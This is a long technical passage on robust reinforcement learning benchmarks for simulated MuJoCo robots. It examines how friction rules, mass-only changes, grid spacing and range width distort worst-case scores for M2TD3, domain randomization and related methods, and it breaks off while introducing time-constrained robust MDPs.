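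A setting called condim determines which friction coefficients a contact uses. A contact has no friction at 1 and only sliding friction at 3, while 4 adds torsional friction and 6 adds rolling friction. When two shapes with different settings touch, the higher setting applies unless one shape has a higher priority. HumanoidStandup's body parts are set to 1 and its floor to 3, so the robot grips the floor but its limbs slide over each other without friction. Walker's shapes are all set to 3, so the torsional and rolling values of 0.1 in its file have no effect.

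The coefficients themselves follow a similar rule, which MuJoCo's documentation states explicitly. If one of the two shapes has a higher priority, its coefficients apply. Otherwise MuJoCo takes the larger value of each coefficient:

$$\mu_{\text{contact}}=\max(\mu_{\text{floor}},\ \mu_{\text{foot}})$$

Contact between a high-friction foot and a slippery floor therefore has the foot's friction value. This is a modelling convention, but a real shoe with good grip still slips on ice.

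### The part of the friction range that has no effect

The Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah sets all vary a constant called "world friction". Neither anchor paper specifies which shapes receive the new value, but the nominal values suggest that the floor does. For Walker, Tanabe and colleagues list 0.7, which is the floor's friction in the Gym file, while the feet have 0.9 and 1.9. For Hopper, they list 1.00, while the foot has 2.0.

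This shows where the nominal number came from, but the code could still write new values to every shape. However, an ordinary TD3 policy scores almost the same on Hopper at all tested frictions from 0.1 to 2.0, as one would expect if the foot keeps its own friction of 2.0. The evidence that the M2TD3 experiments changed only the floor's friction is therefore fairly good. It is weaker for RRLS, which reuses the nominal values but has its own code.

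The Hopper and Walker files don't set any priorities, so MuJoCo uses the larger of the floor's and the foot's friction values when they touch. If only the floor's friction changes, the part of each range below a foot's own friction has no effect on that foot.

| Foot | Foot's own friction | Range for the floor | Part without effect | Friction the foot actually gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
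| Hopper | 2.0 | 0.1–3.0 | 0.1–2.0 (66%) | 2.0–3.0 |
| Walker, right | 0.9 | 0.1–4.0 | 0.1–0.9 (21%) | 0.9–4.0 |
| Walker, left | 1.9 | 0.1–4.0 | 0.1–1.9 (46%) | 1.9–4.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.4, if equal to the floor's nominal value | 0.1–4.0 | 0.1–0.4 (8%) | 0.4–4.0 |

The Walker rows use the older model. With the equal feet of version 5, nearly half the range would do nothing at all.

On this reading, none of the three robots ever has less grip than normal. In the Hopper set, the foot's friction ranges only from its normal value to 1.5 times that, although the set appears to cover everything from near-ice to very rough ground. A good score on this set is therefore not evidence that the policy can handle a slippery floor. In Small Hopper 1, no value in the range changes the foot's grip.

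The flat part of the range also affects training and testing. On Hopper 1, six of the ten tested friction values give the foot the same grip, so the average score includes the normal robot six times. The 1,000 test robots in Hopper 3 include only about 500 different ones. DR trains with normal grip in about two thirds of its episodes. The true return is flat between 0.1 and 2.0, so M2TD3 has no slope there for adjusting its candidate worst cases, and a candidate that starts in that range may stay there until it is randomly redrawn.

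Users can check their own copy in a few minutes by setting the friction to 0.1, running the simulation until a foot touches the ground, and reading the coefficients that MuJoCo stores for that contact. If the sliding coefficient is 2.0 on Hopper, the foot's own friction value is overriding the change.

The simplest fix is to give the feet and the floor the same friction value. Giving the floor a higher priority also works, but it changes the baseline robot by lowering Hopper's nominal contact friction from 2.0 to 1.0.

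The masking also works in the other direction. The opening example in the *Domain Randomization* guide for mjlab, a robot-training library built on a newer version of MuJoCo, draws foot friction from 0.3 to 1.2. On a floor with friction 1.0 and equal priority, draws below 1.0, which make up 78% of the range, would have no effect. The library also lets users set the friction of a particular pair of shapes, which bypasses the rule.

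### Mass without inertia

A body's mass determines how hard it is to get moving in a straight line. Its rotational inertia determines how hard it is to turn, and depends on how far the mass lies from the axis. MuJoCo stores the two in separate fields, so code that overwrites only the mass leaves the inertia at its old value.

For these robots, Zouitine and colleagues list masses and one world friction as parameters that RRLS users can modify, but no inertias. Neither anchor paper mentions adjusting the inertia to match a new mass, so the suites most likely change the mass alone. Printing the inertia before and after a mass change would show whether they do.

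Increasing a body's mass without changing its inertia is equivalent to adding a small, dense weight at its centre, such as a battery in the middle of a torso. Overwriting the mass alone is correct for modelling this change, but not for modelling a part made of thicker or denser material.

For limbs the error is smaller than it first appears, because they mostly turn about a joint at one end. The inertia about the joint is

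$$I_{\text{joint}} = I_{\text{centre}} + m d^2$$

where *m* is the mass and *d* is the distance from the joint to the part's centre. The second term uses the new mass, so it updates automatically. For Walker's thigh, *d* is 0.225 m and the shape in the model file gives an inertia of 0.093 kg m² about the centre. The table compares the thigh's inertia about the hip when only the mass changes with its inertia when both change.

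| Thigh mass | Only the mass changes | Mass and inertia change together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 kg (lowest in the set) | 0.098 | 0.007 |
| 4.06 kg (from the model file) | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| 6.0 kg (highest in the set) | 0.397 | 0.442 |

The thigh is 10% too easy to swing at the heavy end of the range and about 13 times too hard at the light end. The shin and foot swing with the thigh, so the relative error for the whole leg is smaller, but it is still larger at the light end. Changing only the mass is a tolerable shortcut for heavier limbs but a poor one for very light limbs.

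Some of the light robots are physically impossible given their shape. No point of Walker's torso is more than 0.25 m from its centre, so a torso of mass *m* can have an inertia of at most *m* × 0.25². Its stored inertia is about 0.069 kg m², which no arrangement of mass inside the torso could produce if the torso weighed less than 1.1 kg. About a fifth of Walker's torso mass range lies below that limit. At 0.1 kg, the mass would have to sit 0.83 m from the centre, well outside the body.

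An earlier suite, *Continuous Mujoco Modified OpenAI Gym Environments*, scaled both the mass and the width of a limb, by 1.25 for a "big" part and by 0.75 for a "small" one. mjlab has a function that scales mass and inertia together by a factor of e^(2α), so doubling both requires an α of about 0.35. A comment in the sample code describes α from −0.1 to 0.1 as a change of ±10%, but the formula gives a range from 18% lighter to 22% heavier.

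### Constants that depend on the mass

MuJoCo also precomputes some constants from the masses. After changing a mass or an inertia, the code should call mj_setConst to update these constants. Otherwise, the simulation uses the new mass with constants calculated from the old one. Friction doesn't need this step, because MuJoCo reads the coefficients afresh at each contact. Neither anchor paper describes such a call, so it is another thing to check in the code before comparing results from two suites.

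Extreme masses can also make the simulation less accurate. At each step, MuJoCo approximates the contact and joint-limit forces iteratively. The Gym file for HumanoidStandup selects the PGS solver and allows up to 50 iterations. According to MuJoCo's documentation, PGS tends to converge slowly when a model has large mass ratios. In HumanoidStandup 3, an 8 kg thigh can be paired with a 0.1 kg torso, a ratio of 80 to 1. A low score with those masses could partly reflect an inaccurate solution. Repeating the worst few cases with more iterations would show whether it does.

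### Equal steps in the numbers

Equal steps in a test grid can affect the robot very differently, because the relative change in acceleration under a given force depends on the ratio between masses. The mass grid for the Ant's front left leg starts at 0.01 and increases in steps of 0.33. The first step makes the leg 34 times as heavy, while the last makes it 12% heavier. The nominal mass, 0.04, lies inside the first step, so the grid jumps from a quarter of the nominal mass to more than eight times that mass.

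Friction behaves similarly. A leg pushing at an angle slips when the tangent of that angle, measured from the vertical, exceeds the sliding coefficient. Raising the coefficient of both foot and floor from 0.1 to 0.4 increases the largest angle without slipping from 6° to 22°. The same increase from 3.7 to 4.0 adds only 1°. Once a foot has enough grip for the gait, more grip should make little difference, although a policy that relies on some slipping could still trip.

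One remedy is to draw values evenly on a logarithmic scale, which mjlab offers for parameters that span orders of magnitude. With the Ant's leg range, about 24% of these draws would make the leg lighter than nominal, compared with 1% of uniform draws.

A wide range for one part's mass can also make the change to the whole robot look larger than it is. Walker's torso can weigh from 0.1 to 5 kg, a 50-fold range, and its thigh range is even wider. The shapes in the Gym file give a normal total mass of 23.7 kg, but the total only varies from about 16 to 27 kg across the Walker 3 set, and the heaviest Walker is 14% heavier than the normal one. The main difficulty in this set is probably the changing balance of mass between the parts, not the total mass.

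### Motor strength

None of these changes makes the motors stronger. MuJoCo clips each of Walker's control signals to between −1 and 1, and the motors multiply it by 100, so they can't apply more than 100 newton-metres of torque at a joint. The Farama Foundation sets the same signal limits for Hopper.

This is unlikely to matter much for Walker. When standing still on one leg, the normal robot can keep its knee bent as long as the knee is within roughly 0.43 m horizontally of the centre of mass. For the heaviest robot in the set, the limit is 0.38 m, which still leaves plenty of room for a normal gait.

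In the heaviest corner of Ant 3's uncertainty set, the torso and the two front leg segments gain 8.6 kg in total, 26 times the nominal mass of the torso, while the motors stay the same. For a given torque, angular acceleration is inversely proportional to inertia, so some gaits that suit a normal Ant may be physically impossible. M2TD3's worst-case score drops from 4,130 on Ant 2 to 100 on Ant 3, where the second front leg also varies. The drop could be due to weak motors or to a failure to find one policy that suits all of these robots.

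A simple experiment could separate the two explanations. For any policy π,

$$\min_{\omega\in\Omega}J(\pi,\omega)\ \le\ \min_{\omega\in\Omega}\ \max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\omega)$$

The right-hand side is the best possible return on the hardest robot in the set, using a policy made just for that robot. It reflects how weak the motors are for a heavier body, which the ceiling set by the unmodified robot does not. Training an ordinary TD3 policy on the worst robot alone would give a rough estimate of this return. If that policy also scores about 100, the robot itself is probably limiting the score, although the TD3 training could also have failed. If it scores 3,000, the motors are strong enough and the robust policy has room to improve.

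## How the width of the range changes scores and rankings

Suppose that one uncertainty set lies entirely inside another. Any policy's worst case over the larger set is at least as bad as over the smaller one, because the minimum covers all the old robots and some new ones. The same therefore holds for the best achievable scores:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\omega\in\Omega_{\text{large}}}J(\pi,\omega)\ \le\ \max_{\pi}\ \min_{\omega\in\Omega_{\text{small}}}J(\pi,\omega)$$

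This follows from the usual definition of the problem, as given for instance in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

The inequality doesn't determine how far the worst-case score falls when the set grows. The score may not fall if the added robots are easy, but a single hard one can lower it sharply. The average score can even rise. The inequality also concerns the best possible policies, whereas benchmark tables report scores for the policies that a training algorithm found. Measured worst-case scores can therefore rise when the set grows, and the ranking of methods can change.

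### Two friction ranges

Tanabe and colleagues tested the effect of width by giving Hopper and HalfCheetah a narrower and a wider friction range, all starting at 0.1. They used their standard test, with ten policies per method and 30 episodes at each of ten friction values. The table gives the mean worst-case score and its standard error.

| Method | Hopper, up to 2.0 | Hopper, up to 3.0 | HalfCheetah, up to 3.0 | HalfCheetah, up to 4.0 |
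| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD3 | 2,840 ± 220 | 400 ± 20 | 30 ± 110 | −340 ± 40 |
| DR | 3,420 ± 110 | 528 ± 255 | 6,760 ± 180 | 3,190 ± 80 |
| M2TD3 | 2,880 ± 320 | 621 ± 45 | 5,270 ± 120 | 3,140 ± 100 |
| SoftM2TD3 | 2,230 ± 320 | 598 ± 23 | 5,070 ± 140 | 3,240 ± 80 |

Every score falls as the range widens. On Hopper, raising the upper limit from 2.0 to 3.0 lowers each method's worst-case score by between 73% and 86%.

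DR has the higher mean score on both narrow ranges, M2TD3 has the higher mean on the wide Hopper range, and the two are about equal on the wide HalfCheetah range. The change on HalfCheetah is real, because DR's lead of 1,490 points on the narrow range is about seven times its standard error and the gap on the wide range is only 50 points. The reversal on Hopper is less certain, because DR's lead of 540 on the narrow range is only 1.6 times its standard error and M2TD3's lead of 93 on the wide range is well within the noise.

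Most of that noise comes from DR's standard error of 255, which is strangely large compared with its 15 on Hopper 2 and 35 on Hopper 3. One DR run scoring about 2,800 and nine scoring about 270 would produce this mean and standard error, in which case one policy nearly solved the wide range and the other nine did worse than plain TD3. The 255 could also be a misprint for 25.5. M2TD3's lead would then be about 1.8 standard errors, which is still not conclusive.

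### What wider training costs inside the old range

TD3 never trains on the uncertainty set, so its score drops only because the test is harder. For DR and M2TD3, widening the range also changes the learned policy, and the HalfCheetah averages show that this affects their scores.

DR's average score fell from 8,110 on the narrow range to 5,930 on the wide one. Seven of the ten friction values in the wide test are below 3.0, so they also fall within the narrow range. At the other three, DR's mean return can't be lower than its worst-case score of 3,190, so its returns at the seven can average at most about 7,100. That is about 1,000 less than its average when it trained on the narrow range. For M2TD3, the same calculation gives at most 4,210, compared with 6,000 when it trained on the narrow range.

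Both methods therefore got worse at frictions they had previously handled, and M2TD3 declined more. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the likely mechanism. A policy trained across very different dynamics may learn to choose actions that are safe everywhere, which makes it cautious even on the nominal robot. M2TD3's objective further encourages this caution because it counts only the minimum return.

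### Why DR can win at M2TD3's own objective

DR leads on the narrow ranges even though M2TD3, unlike DR, is designed to maximize the worst-case score. Both use the same policy network, so M2TD3 could in principle have learned DR's policy. An ideal max-min method would therefore have scored at least 6,760 on the narrow HalfCheetah range. M2TD3 scored at least 1,490 points, or 22%, below the best achievable score.

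Tanabe and colleagues suggest that the max-min optimization is the cause, since improving a minimum is generally less stable than improving an average. When the return hardly varies over the uncertainty set, a policy with a high average return also has a high minimum, so the method that is easier to optimize scores higher.

This fits the narrow Hopper range very well, where DR averaged 3,440 and scored 3,420 at its worst. It fits HalfCheetah less well. There, DR's worst-case score was 17% below its average, and an ordinary TD3 policy's score dropped from about 10,200 on the unmodified robot to 30 at the worst friction. Friction clearly matters on that range, but DR seems to have benefited because a single policy can cope with all of it.

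Tanabe and colleagues propose SoftM2TD3 as a remedy. It improves the policy's weighted average performance across all five candidates, rather than only its performance on the worst one, and gives more weight to candidates that have recently been the worst more often. If the same candidate is nearly always the worst, SoftM2TD3 behaves like M2TD3. If all five are the worst about equally often, it comes closer to DR.

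SoftM2TD3 did not help most on the narrow ranges, although it should have, because the candidates are expected to take turns as the worst case when the return is nearly flat. It scored 200 points below M2TD3 on the narrow HalfCheetah range and 650 below it on the narrow Hopper range, but both gaps are within 1.5 standard errors. Over all 19 tasks, it beat M2TD3 on nine.

So the max-min update may not be the only thing limiting M2TD3's performance. Its critic has to learn the effect of an extra input, and its training episodes cluster around the candidates instead of covering the range evenly. Either could slow learning, but Tanabe and colleagues ran their ablations (tests that remove or change one component at a time) only on InvertedPendulum 1, where M2TD3 already outperformed DR.

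### Does the friction rule explain the Hopper drop?

MuJoCo uses the larger of the friction values of two touching surfaces. If the experiment changed only the floor's friction, changes within the narrow range therefore have no effect, and the narrow Hopper test runs the same normal robot ten times. In that case, the drop from 2,840 to 400 must come entirely from the extra grip at friction values between 2.0 and 3.0.

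TD3's scores fit this account. The wide test has six friction values up to 2.0 and four above it (2.03, 2.36, 2.68 and 3.00). If TD3 earns 2,970, its average over the narrow range, at each of the first six, then its overall average of 2,390 implies an average of about 1,520 at the other four. This average and TD3's lowest score of around 400 are what we would expect if its return were flat up to 2.0 and then fell steeply. A policy tuned to a foot that slips a little could easily trip when higher friction makes the foot stick.

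If the narrow range has no effect, DR trains on the normal Hopper in every episode, as TD3 does, and the two should score the same. This prediction fits less well, because DR scored 580 points more, a gap of about 2.4 standard errors that chance would rarely produce. Their training lengths may have differed, because Tanabe and colleagues set training length by the number of varied constants, and TD3 has none.

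If the friction rule does explain the drop, the narrow range in the Hopper experiment has no effective uncertainty, while the wide range raises friction by up to 50% above normal. DR's lead on the narrow range would then reflect how well each method learns to hop, not how robust it is. The HalfCheetah result doesn't have this problem, since only a small part of that robot's range has no effect under the rule.

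### Larger sets with higher scores

M2TD3's worst-case score is higher on Ant 2 than on Ant 1, and it is also higher on the second Walker set than on the first. In both environments, the second set contains the first, so the best achievable worst-case score can't be higher on the second.

| Robot | Method | Worst case, set 1 | Worst case, set 2 | Average, set 1 | Average, set 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
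| Ant | M2TD3 | 3,840 ± 100 | 4,130 ± 110 | 4,510 ± 80 | 5,440 ± 50 |
| Ant | DR | 3,510 ± 80 | 1,640 ± 130 | 5,250 ± 100 | 6,320 ± 90 |
| Ant | TD3 | 2,220 ± 500 | 1,590 ± 80 | 2,760 ± 500 | 2,280 ± 90 |
| Walker | M2TD3 | 2,830 ± 390 | 3,140 ± 390 | 3,700 ± 310 | 4,720 ± 120 |
| Walker | DR | 2,190 ± 400 | 2,310 ± 500 | 3,590 ± 260 | 4,540 ± 310 |
| Walker | TD3 | 680 ± 120 | 280 ± 70 | 3,120 ± 200 | 2,700 ± 200 |

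The Walker increase of 310 is smaller than its standard error of about 550, so it may be due to chance. The Ant increase of 290 is about twice its standard error and deserves more attention.

On both robots, the averages of M2TD3 and DR are around 1,000 points higher on the larger set, most likely because the methods trained longer. They trained for 4 million steps on the sets with two constants, twice as many as on the sets with one. TD3's policies, which trained on neither set, have lower averages on the larger set for both robots, so the versions of the robots that it adds are not easier for an ordinary policy. A policy trained with a heavier front leg might also learn to exploit it, and these figures can't rule that out.

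If an M2TD3 policy really scores at least 4,130 throughout Ant 2, it also scores at least 4,130 throughout Ant 1, because Ant 2 contains Ant 1. M2TD3's score of 3,840 on Ant 1 would then be lower than the best achievable score. Training on Ant 1 for 4 million steps would show how much of the shortfall was due to the number of training steps.

That argument has a gap because the test grids, unlike the sets, are not nested. In Ant 2, the two lightest test masses for the front left leg are 0.01 and 0.34, and the nominal mass of 0.04 falls between them. None of the ten robots in the Ant 1 test is among the 100 in the Ant 2 test. Walker 2 tests torso masses of 3.37 and 3.91 but not the nominal 3.53. A policy could have a weakness at the nominal value that only the smaller set's test would catch. The same can happen in the RRLS tests, because SuReLI also divides each range evenly when it builds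 them. Adding the nominal value to every axis of the grid would fix this.

The grid probably isn't the main cause of the anomaly on Ant, because TD3 scored lower on the Ant 2 test. Noise would also tend to produce the opposite of the anomaly, since the minimum of 100 noisy averages tends to be lower than the minimum of ten.

### When one corner decides the score

Suppose the best possible score at one corner of the set is 100. No policy's worst-case score can then exceed 100, so a policy that scores 100 everywhere ties for first place with one that scores 100 at that corner and 5,000 everywhere else.

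A very small part of the parameter range can determine the worst-case score, as in InvertedPendulum 2. DR averaged 918 out of 1,000 over the 100 robots in the test, so it lost about 8,200 points in total. Its worst-case score was 57, from a robot whose pole fell after 57 steps, and each such failure loses 943 points. On average, at most about nine of the 100 robots can have failed that badly, and it may have been only one. The worst-case score doesn't measure how DR performed on the other 91 or more.

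A policy can do better on the robots where DR failed, since M2TD3's worst-case score on the same set was about six times as high as DR's. But M2TD3's average score was about 300 points lower. Whether the better worst case is worth the lower average depends on whether those combinations of pole and cart will occur in use.

The low scores on Ant 3 probably do not come from an impossible corner, even though the motors are weak for the heaviest bodies. An Ant that applies no torque earns the survival bonus of 1 point per step, so it would finish with about 1,000 points at any combination of masses, provided that its torso stays more than 0.2 m above the ground and the contact penalty is small. The best worst-case score that Tanabe and colleagues report on Ant 3 is 100. Running the simulator with zero actions at the eight corners of the set would show whether the motionless Ant stays up. If it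 does, every method they report scores far below what is achievable.

A policy that never takes a step would win the worst-case ranking on Ant 3. M2TD3 averages 2,660 and DR averages 3,620, which shows that their policies walk reasonably well on many of the robots, but the worst-case score doesn't reflect this.

A near-impossible corner can distort training as well as scoring. M2TD3 is more likely to train near candidates that have often been the worst. At every update, it shifts this weighting towards the current worst candidate by a fraction 1/*T*, where *T* is the length of the last episode, so each shift is 20 times as large after a 50-step episode as after a full 1,000-step one. Tanabe and colleagues chose this rule so that training would quickly concentrate on bad constants, and their preliminary experiments supported it. But if a robot falls at once whatever the policy does, the rule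 directs more training to constants where the policy cannot improve. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* similarly warns that randomising constants into implausible or inconsistent combinations can teach a policy the wrong lessons.

### Regret

One way to deal with such corners is to judge each policy against what is possible on each robot. Regret is the gap between a policy's return and the best return that any policy could get with the same constants:

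$$\text{regret}(\pi,\omega)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\omega)-J(\pi,\omega)$$

The aim is then to minimize the maximum regret over the set. In this invented example, one policy has the best worst-case score and another has the smallest maximum regret.

| Robot | Best possible return | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 3,200 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Heavy | 3,000 | 2,700 | 400 |
| Near-impossible corner | 100 | 60 | 100 |
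| *Worst-case score* | | 60 | 100 |
| *Largest regret* | | 300 | 2,700 |

Policy B has the better worst-case score because it scores 40 points higher in the corner. Policy A is far better by regret, because its score in the corner is close to the best achievable there. The policy that keeps the Ant motionless would also have a large regret on any version of the robot that can walk.

Tanabe and colleagues mention two methods from 2020 that minimize this gap, and describe them as aiming for good performance across the set without the excessive caution that worst-case optimization often brings. The smallest achievable maximum regret still can't fall as the set grows, but adding a robot that no policy can control well raises it very little.

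Calculating regret requires finding the best return for each robot. For the 1,000 robots in an Ant 3 test, training one specialist on each for 2 million steps would take 2 billion steps, 400 times as many as training a single M2TD3 policy. Training specialists only at the nominal robot and the eight corners would be feasible, but the largest regret may occur on a different robot.

The specialists can also perform poorly. TD3 trained and tested on the unmodified Ant scored 3,020, while DR averaged 5,250 over the whole range of torso masses in Ant 1. DR's regret against such specialists could well be negative. A researcher would need several seeds per robot, and probably a better algorithm than TD3, to trust the reference values.

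Regret also lacks the guarantee of minimum performance that makes the worst-case score attractive. Someone who buys a robot arm with a worst-case score of 2,000 knows roughly the least it will achieve, provided the arm lies within the set. With a maximum regret of 300, the buyer knows only that no other controller would do much better on that arm, and all of them might do badly. Absolute regret also gives more weight to robots on which high returns are possible, because a controller can fall further short of the best return on them.

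### Width studies from 2025 and 2026

Tanabe and colleagues changed the training range and the test range together. Later studies have mostly kept the tests the same while varying the training range, which separates the effect of the training range from that of the test range.

The most systematic study is *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, by Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026). They used 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of robots simulated with MuJoCo, and three training methods: PPO, SAC (which reuses stored experience, as TD3 does) and TD-MPC2 (which learns a model of the robot and plans with it). They trained each method on the nominal robot and on four increasingly wide parameter ranges, defined as multiples of the nominal values.

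| Range | Mass | Joint damping | Motor strength | Friction | Link length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.70 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–2.00 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–3.00 | 0.50–1.60 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 |
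| Shifted test | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.50–2.00 | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.30–1.50 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

Every policy was tested on 15 near-normal robots, drawn from the same ranges as the narrow training, and on 15 shifted robots outside those ranges. On the near-normal robots, narrow randomisation often improved on nominal training, but widening the range further could undo part of the gain. On the shifted robots, broad and extensive training did not consistently beat narrow or moderate training, even though only the broad and extensive ranges fully covered these robots. None of the three methods had a consistent advantage under randomisation.

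The shifted result is stronger than it looks because, if the test values were drawn evenly and independently, only about 1% of shifted robots would have all five constants within the moderate range. Policies trained on that range were therefore extrapolating in almost every test, yet they often performed about as well as policies that had trained on robots like these.

Hamed and colleagues explain this as a trade-off, in which wider ranges cover more robots but make the learning problem harder and spread the experience more thinly. With five constants, few episodes have all of them within the near-normal ranges, about 2.7% under broad training and about one in 600 under extensive training. Even the extensive ranges are modest compared with the M2TD3 sets. They allow masses of at most 1.8 times nominal, while the M2TD3 sets allow about 75 times nominal for one of the Ant's legs.

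These results don't directly show how the methods would rank by worst-case return, because Hamed and colleagues report the spread of returns over 15 sampled robots rather than the minimum over a grid. They also show only the best of each method's training runs, which would hide any tendency for training on a wide range to fail more often.

A medium width also did best on a humanoid robot. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three widths by how closely the robot follows a commanded forward speed. The error was 0.35 m/s with the narrow range, 0.20 with the medium one, which was the reference, and 0.27 with the wide one. Sideways speed and turning hardly depended on the width. The researchers had already tuned the reference range to balance robustness and accuracy, so its lower error is unsurprising, but the comparison shows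 that a range can be too narrow as well as too wide.

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the radius of an uncertainty set around a learned model of the Hopper robot. The method plans against an adversary that can disturb the model's predictions within that radius. Robustness to changes in torso mass improved as the radius grew, held steady between 0.045 and 0.075, and was lower at 0.12.

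The best radius also depends on how severe the test is. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained policies on recorded Hopper data and tested them at three noise levels. A small radius was enough at the lowest level, while the highest required a radius of 20 or 50 instead of 1. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) reports a similar result for a simple betting game where the planner assumes a 60% chance of winning each bet. Planners with small uncertainty sets did better when the true chance was 60% or more, but their success rate dropped sharply when it was lower.

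Researchers who choose the radius after seeing the test scores give their method information about the size of the mismatch, which they would not have for a real robot.

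## Parameters that stay fixed and parameters that change during an episode

An uncertainty set limits how heavy or slippery a robot can be, but it doesn't determine whether the mass or friction can change while the robot is moving. The usual robust objective assumes static uncertainty, with the same constants ω for the whole episode. Under dynamic uncertainty, an adversary may pick new constants at every time step, and the objective becomes

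$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\omega_0,\,\omega_1,\,\omega_2,\ldots\in\Omega}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

An adversary that can change the parameters during an episode can also keep them fixed, so a policy's worst-case performance against it is never better than its worst-case performance with fixed parameters. A guarantee for changing parameters therefore also covers fixed ones, but not necessarily the other way around.

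### A two-phase example

Suppose an episode has two phases. With low friction, a policy earns a reward of 1 in the first phase and 3 in the second. With high friction, it earns 3 and then 1.

| Friction | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low throughout | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| High throughout | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Low, then high | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| High, then low | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If the friction stays fixed, the policy always earns 4, so its static worst case is 4. If an adversary switches the friction from low to high between the phases, the policy earns only 2.

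A cautious policy that earns 1.5 in each phase at any friction would return 3. Its worst-case return is lower than the original policy's under static uncertainty (3 against 4) but higher under dynamic uncertainty (3 against 2). If the friction never changes in reality, planning against the switching adversary loses 1 point. If it does change, planning for fixed friction can also lose 1 point, and the return can fall below the minimum of 4 calculated for fixed friction.

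### The robust Bellman equation and rectangular sets

Many robust algorithms build on the dynamic version because it breaks a long episode into single steps. Let V(s) be the best worst-case return from state *s* onwards. The robust Bellman equation is

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}$$

where 𝒫ₛ,ₐ contains the transition rules that the adversary may use after action *a* in state *s*. In the two-phase example (with γ = 1), the calculation starts at the end. Phase 2 is worth min(3, 1) = 1, so phase 1 is worth min(1 + 1, 3 + 1) = 2. The equation gives the switching adversary's answer because each minimum ignores which friction applied in the other phase.

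That independence is what defines a rectangular set. Formally, the set is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$$

An uncertainty set is rectangular if the transition probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in other states. A shared friction value or torso mass prevents this because it applies in every state, and Zouitine and colleagues describe the RRLS parameter sets as non-rectangular.

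For a rectangular set, a static adversary can do as much damage as a dynamic one against a policy that looks only at the current state. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) reproduces this 2005 result by Garud Iyengar, along with the original definitions. Iyengar defines a static adversary as one that must make the same choice every time the same state and action recur. The two phases in the example are different states, so with a rectangular set even this static adversary could combine low friction in phase 1 with high friction in phase 2, and the worst case would be 2 for either adversary. The gap between 4 and 2 appears only because both phases share one physical friction value.

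The result also depends on the policy having no memory. A reward of 1 in phase 1 shows that the friction is low, and a policy with memory can use this information in phase 2 under static uncertainty, but not when an adversary can change the friction between phases. The best policy for the static problem may therefore need memory, and finding it is NP-hard.

Theorists still have good reasons to use rectangular sets. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), without any assumption about the set, it is NP-hard to compute or even approximate the worst case of a single given policy. Weaker forms of rectangularity include s-rectangular sets, which let the adversary choose separately for each state but can link the actions within a state, and r-rectangular sets, which build all transitions from a few shared factors. Neither form includes the other. A set of possible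 torso masses isn't s-rectangular either, because the mass links transitions in different states. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that keeps the problem tractable, so a simple exact method for masses shared across states seems unlikely.

### M3DDPG and the cost of too strong an adversary

M3DDPG (Minimax Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), which Li and colleagues published in 2019 for games with several players, shows what happens when an algorithm assumes the wrong kind of adversary. Tanabe and colleagues adapted it to uncertain constants and compared it with M2-DDPG, the version of their own method that runs on DDPG. Both methods train a critic Q(s, a, ω) that takes the constants as an input. They differ in the target towards which they train it:

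$$\text{M2-DDPG:}\quad r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'),\omega)$$

$$\text{M3DDPG:}\quad r+\gamma\,\min_{\omega'}Q(s',\pi(s'),\omega')$$

M2-DDPG keeps the same ω in the next step, so its critic learns the return on a robot that doesn't change. M3DDPG assumes a new worst-case ω′ at every step.

All the tests kept the parameters fixed during each episode. M2-DDPG had the higher worst-case score on 17 of the 19 tasks. On HalfCheetah 1, for example, it scored 2,240 and M3DDPG scored −130. M3DDPG's small leads on HumanoidStandup 2 and 3 are well within the noise. M2-DDPG also had the higher average score on 18 tasks, so M3DDPG's more conservative approach didn't improve performance elsewhere in the uncertainty set.

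Small Hopper 1 is a rough check on this explanation. If the experiment changed only the floor's friction, no value in that range affects the foot's grip, so an adversary gains nothing by switching between values. The two methods should then score about the same, and they did, with 1,400 for M2-DDPG and 1,390 for M3DDPG.

Tanabe and colleagues didn't test M3DDPG against constants that change during an episode, so these results don't show that it is worse in that setting. Zouitine and colleagues count M2TD3 among the methods that solve the dynamic problem, but Tanabe and colleagues say that it assumes fixed constants. The critic's target supports Tanabe and colleagues' description.

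### Limiting how fast the constants can drift

Between constants that never change and constants that jump at every step lies slow drift. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, let the adversary change the constants at every step, but only by a limited amount:

$$\lVert\omega_{t+1}-\omega_t\rVert\le L$$

Where the adversary can go next now depends on where it is, so the value function has to include the current constants:

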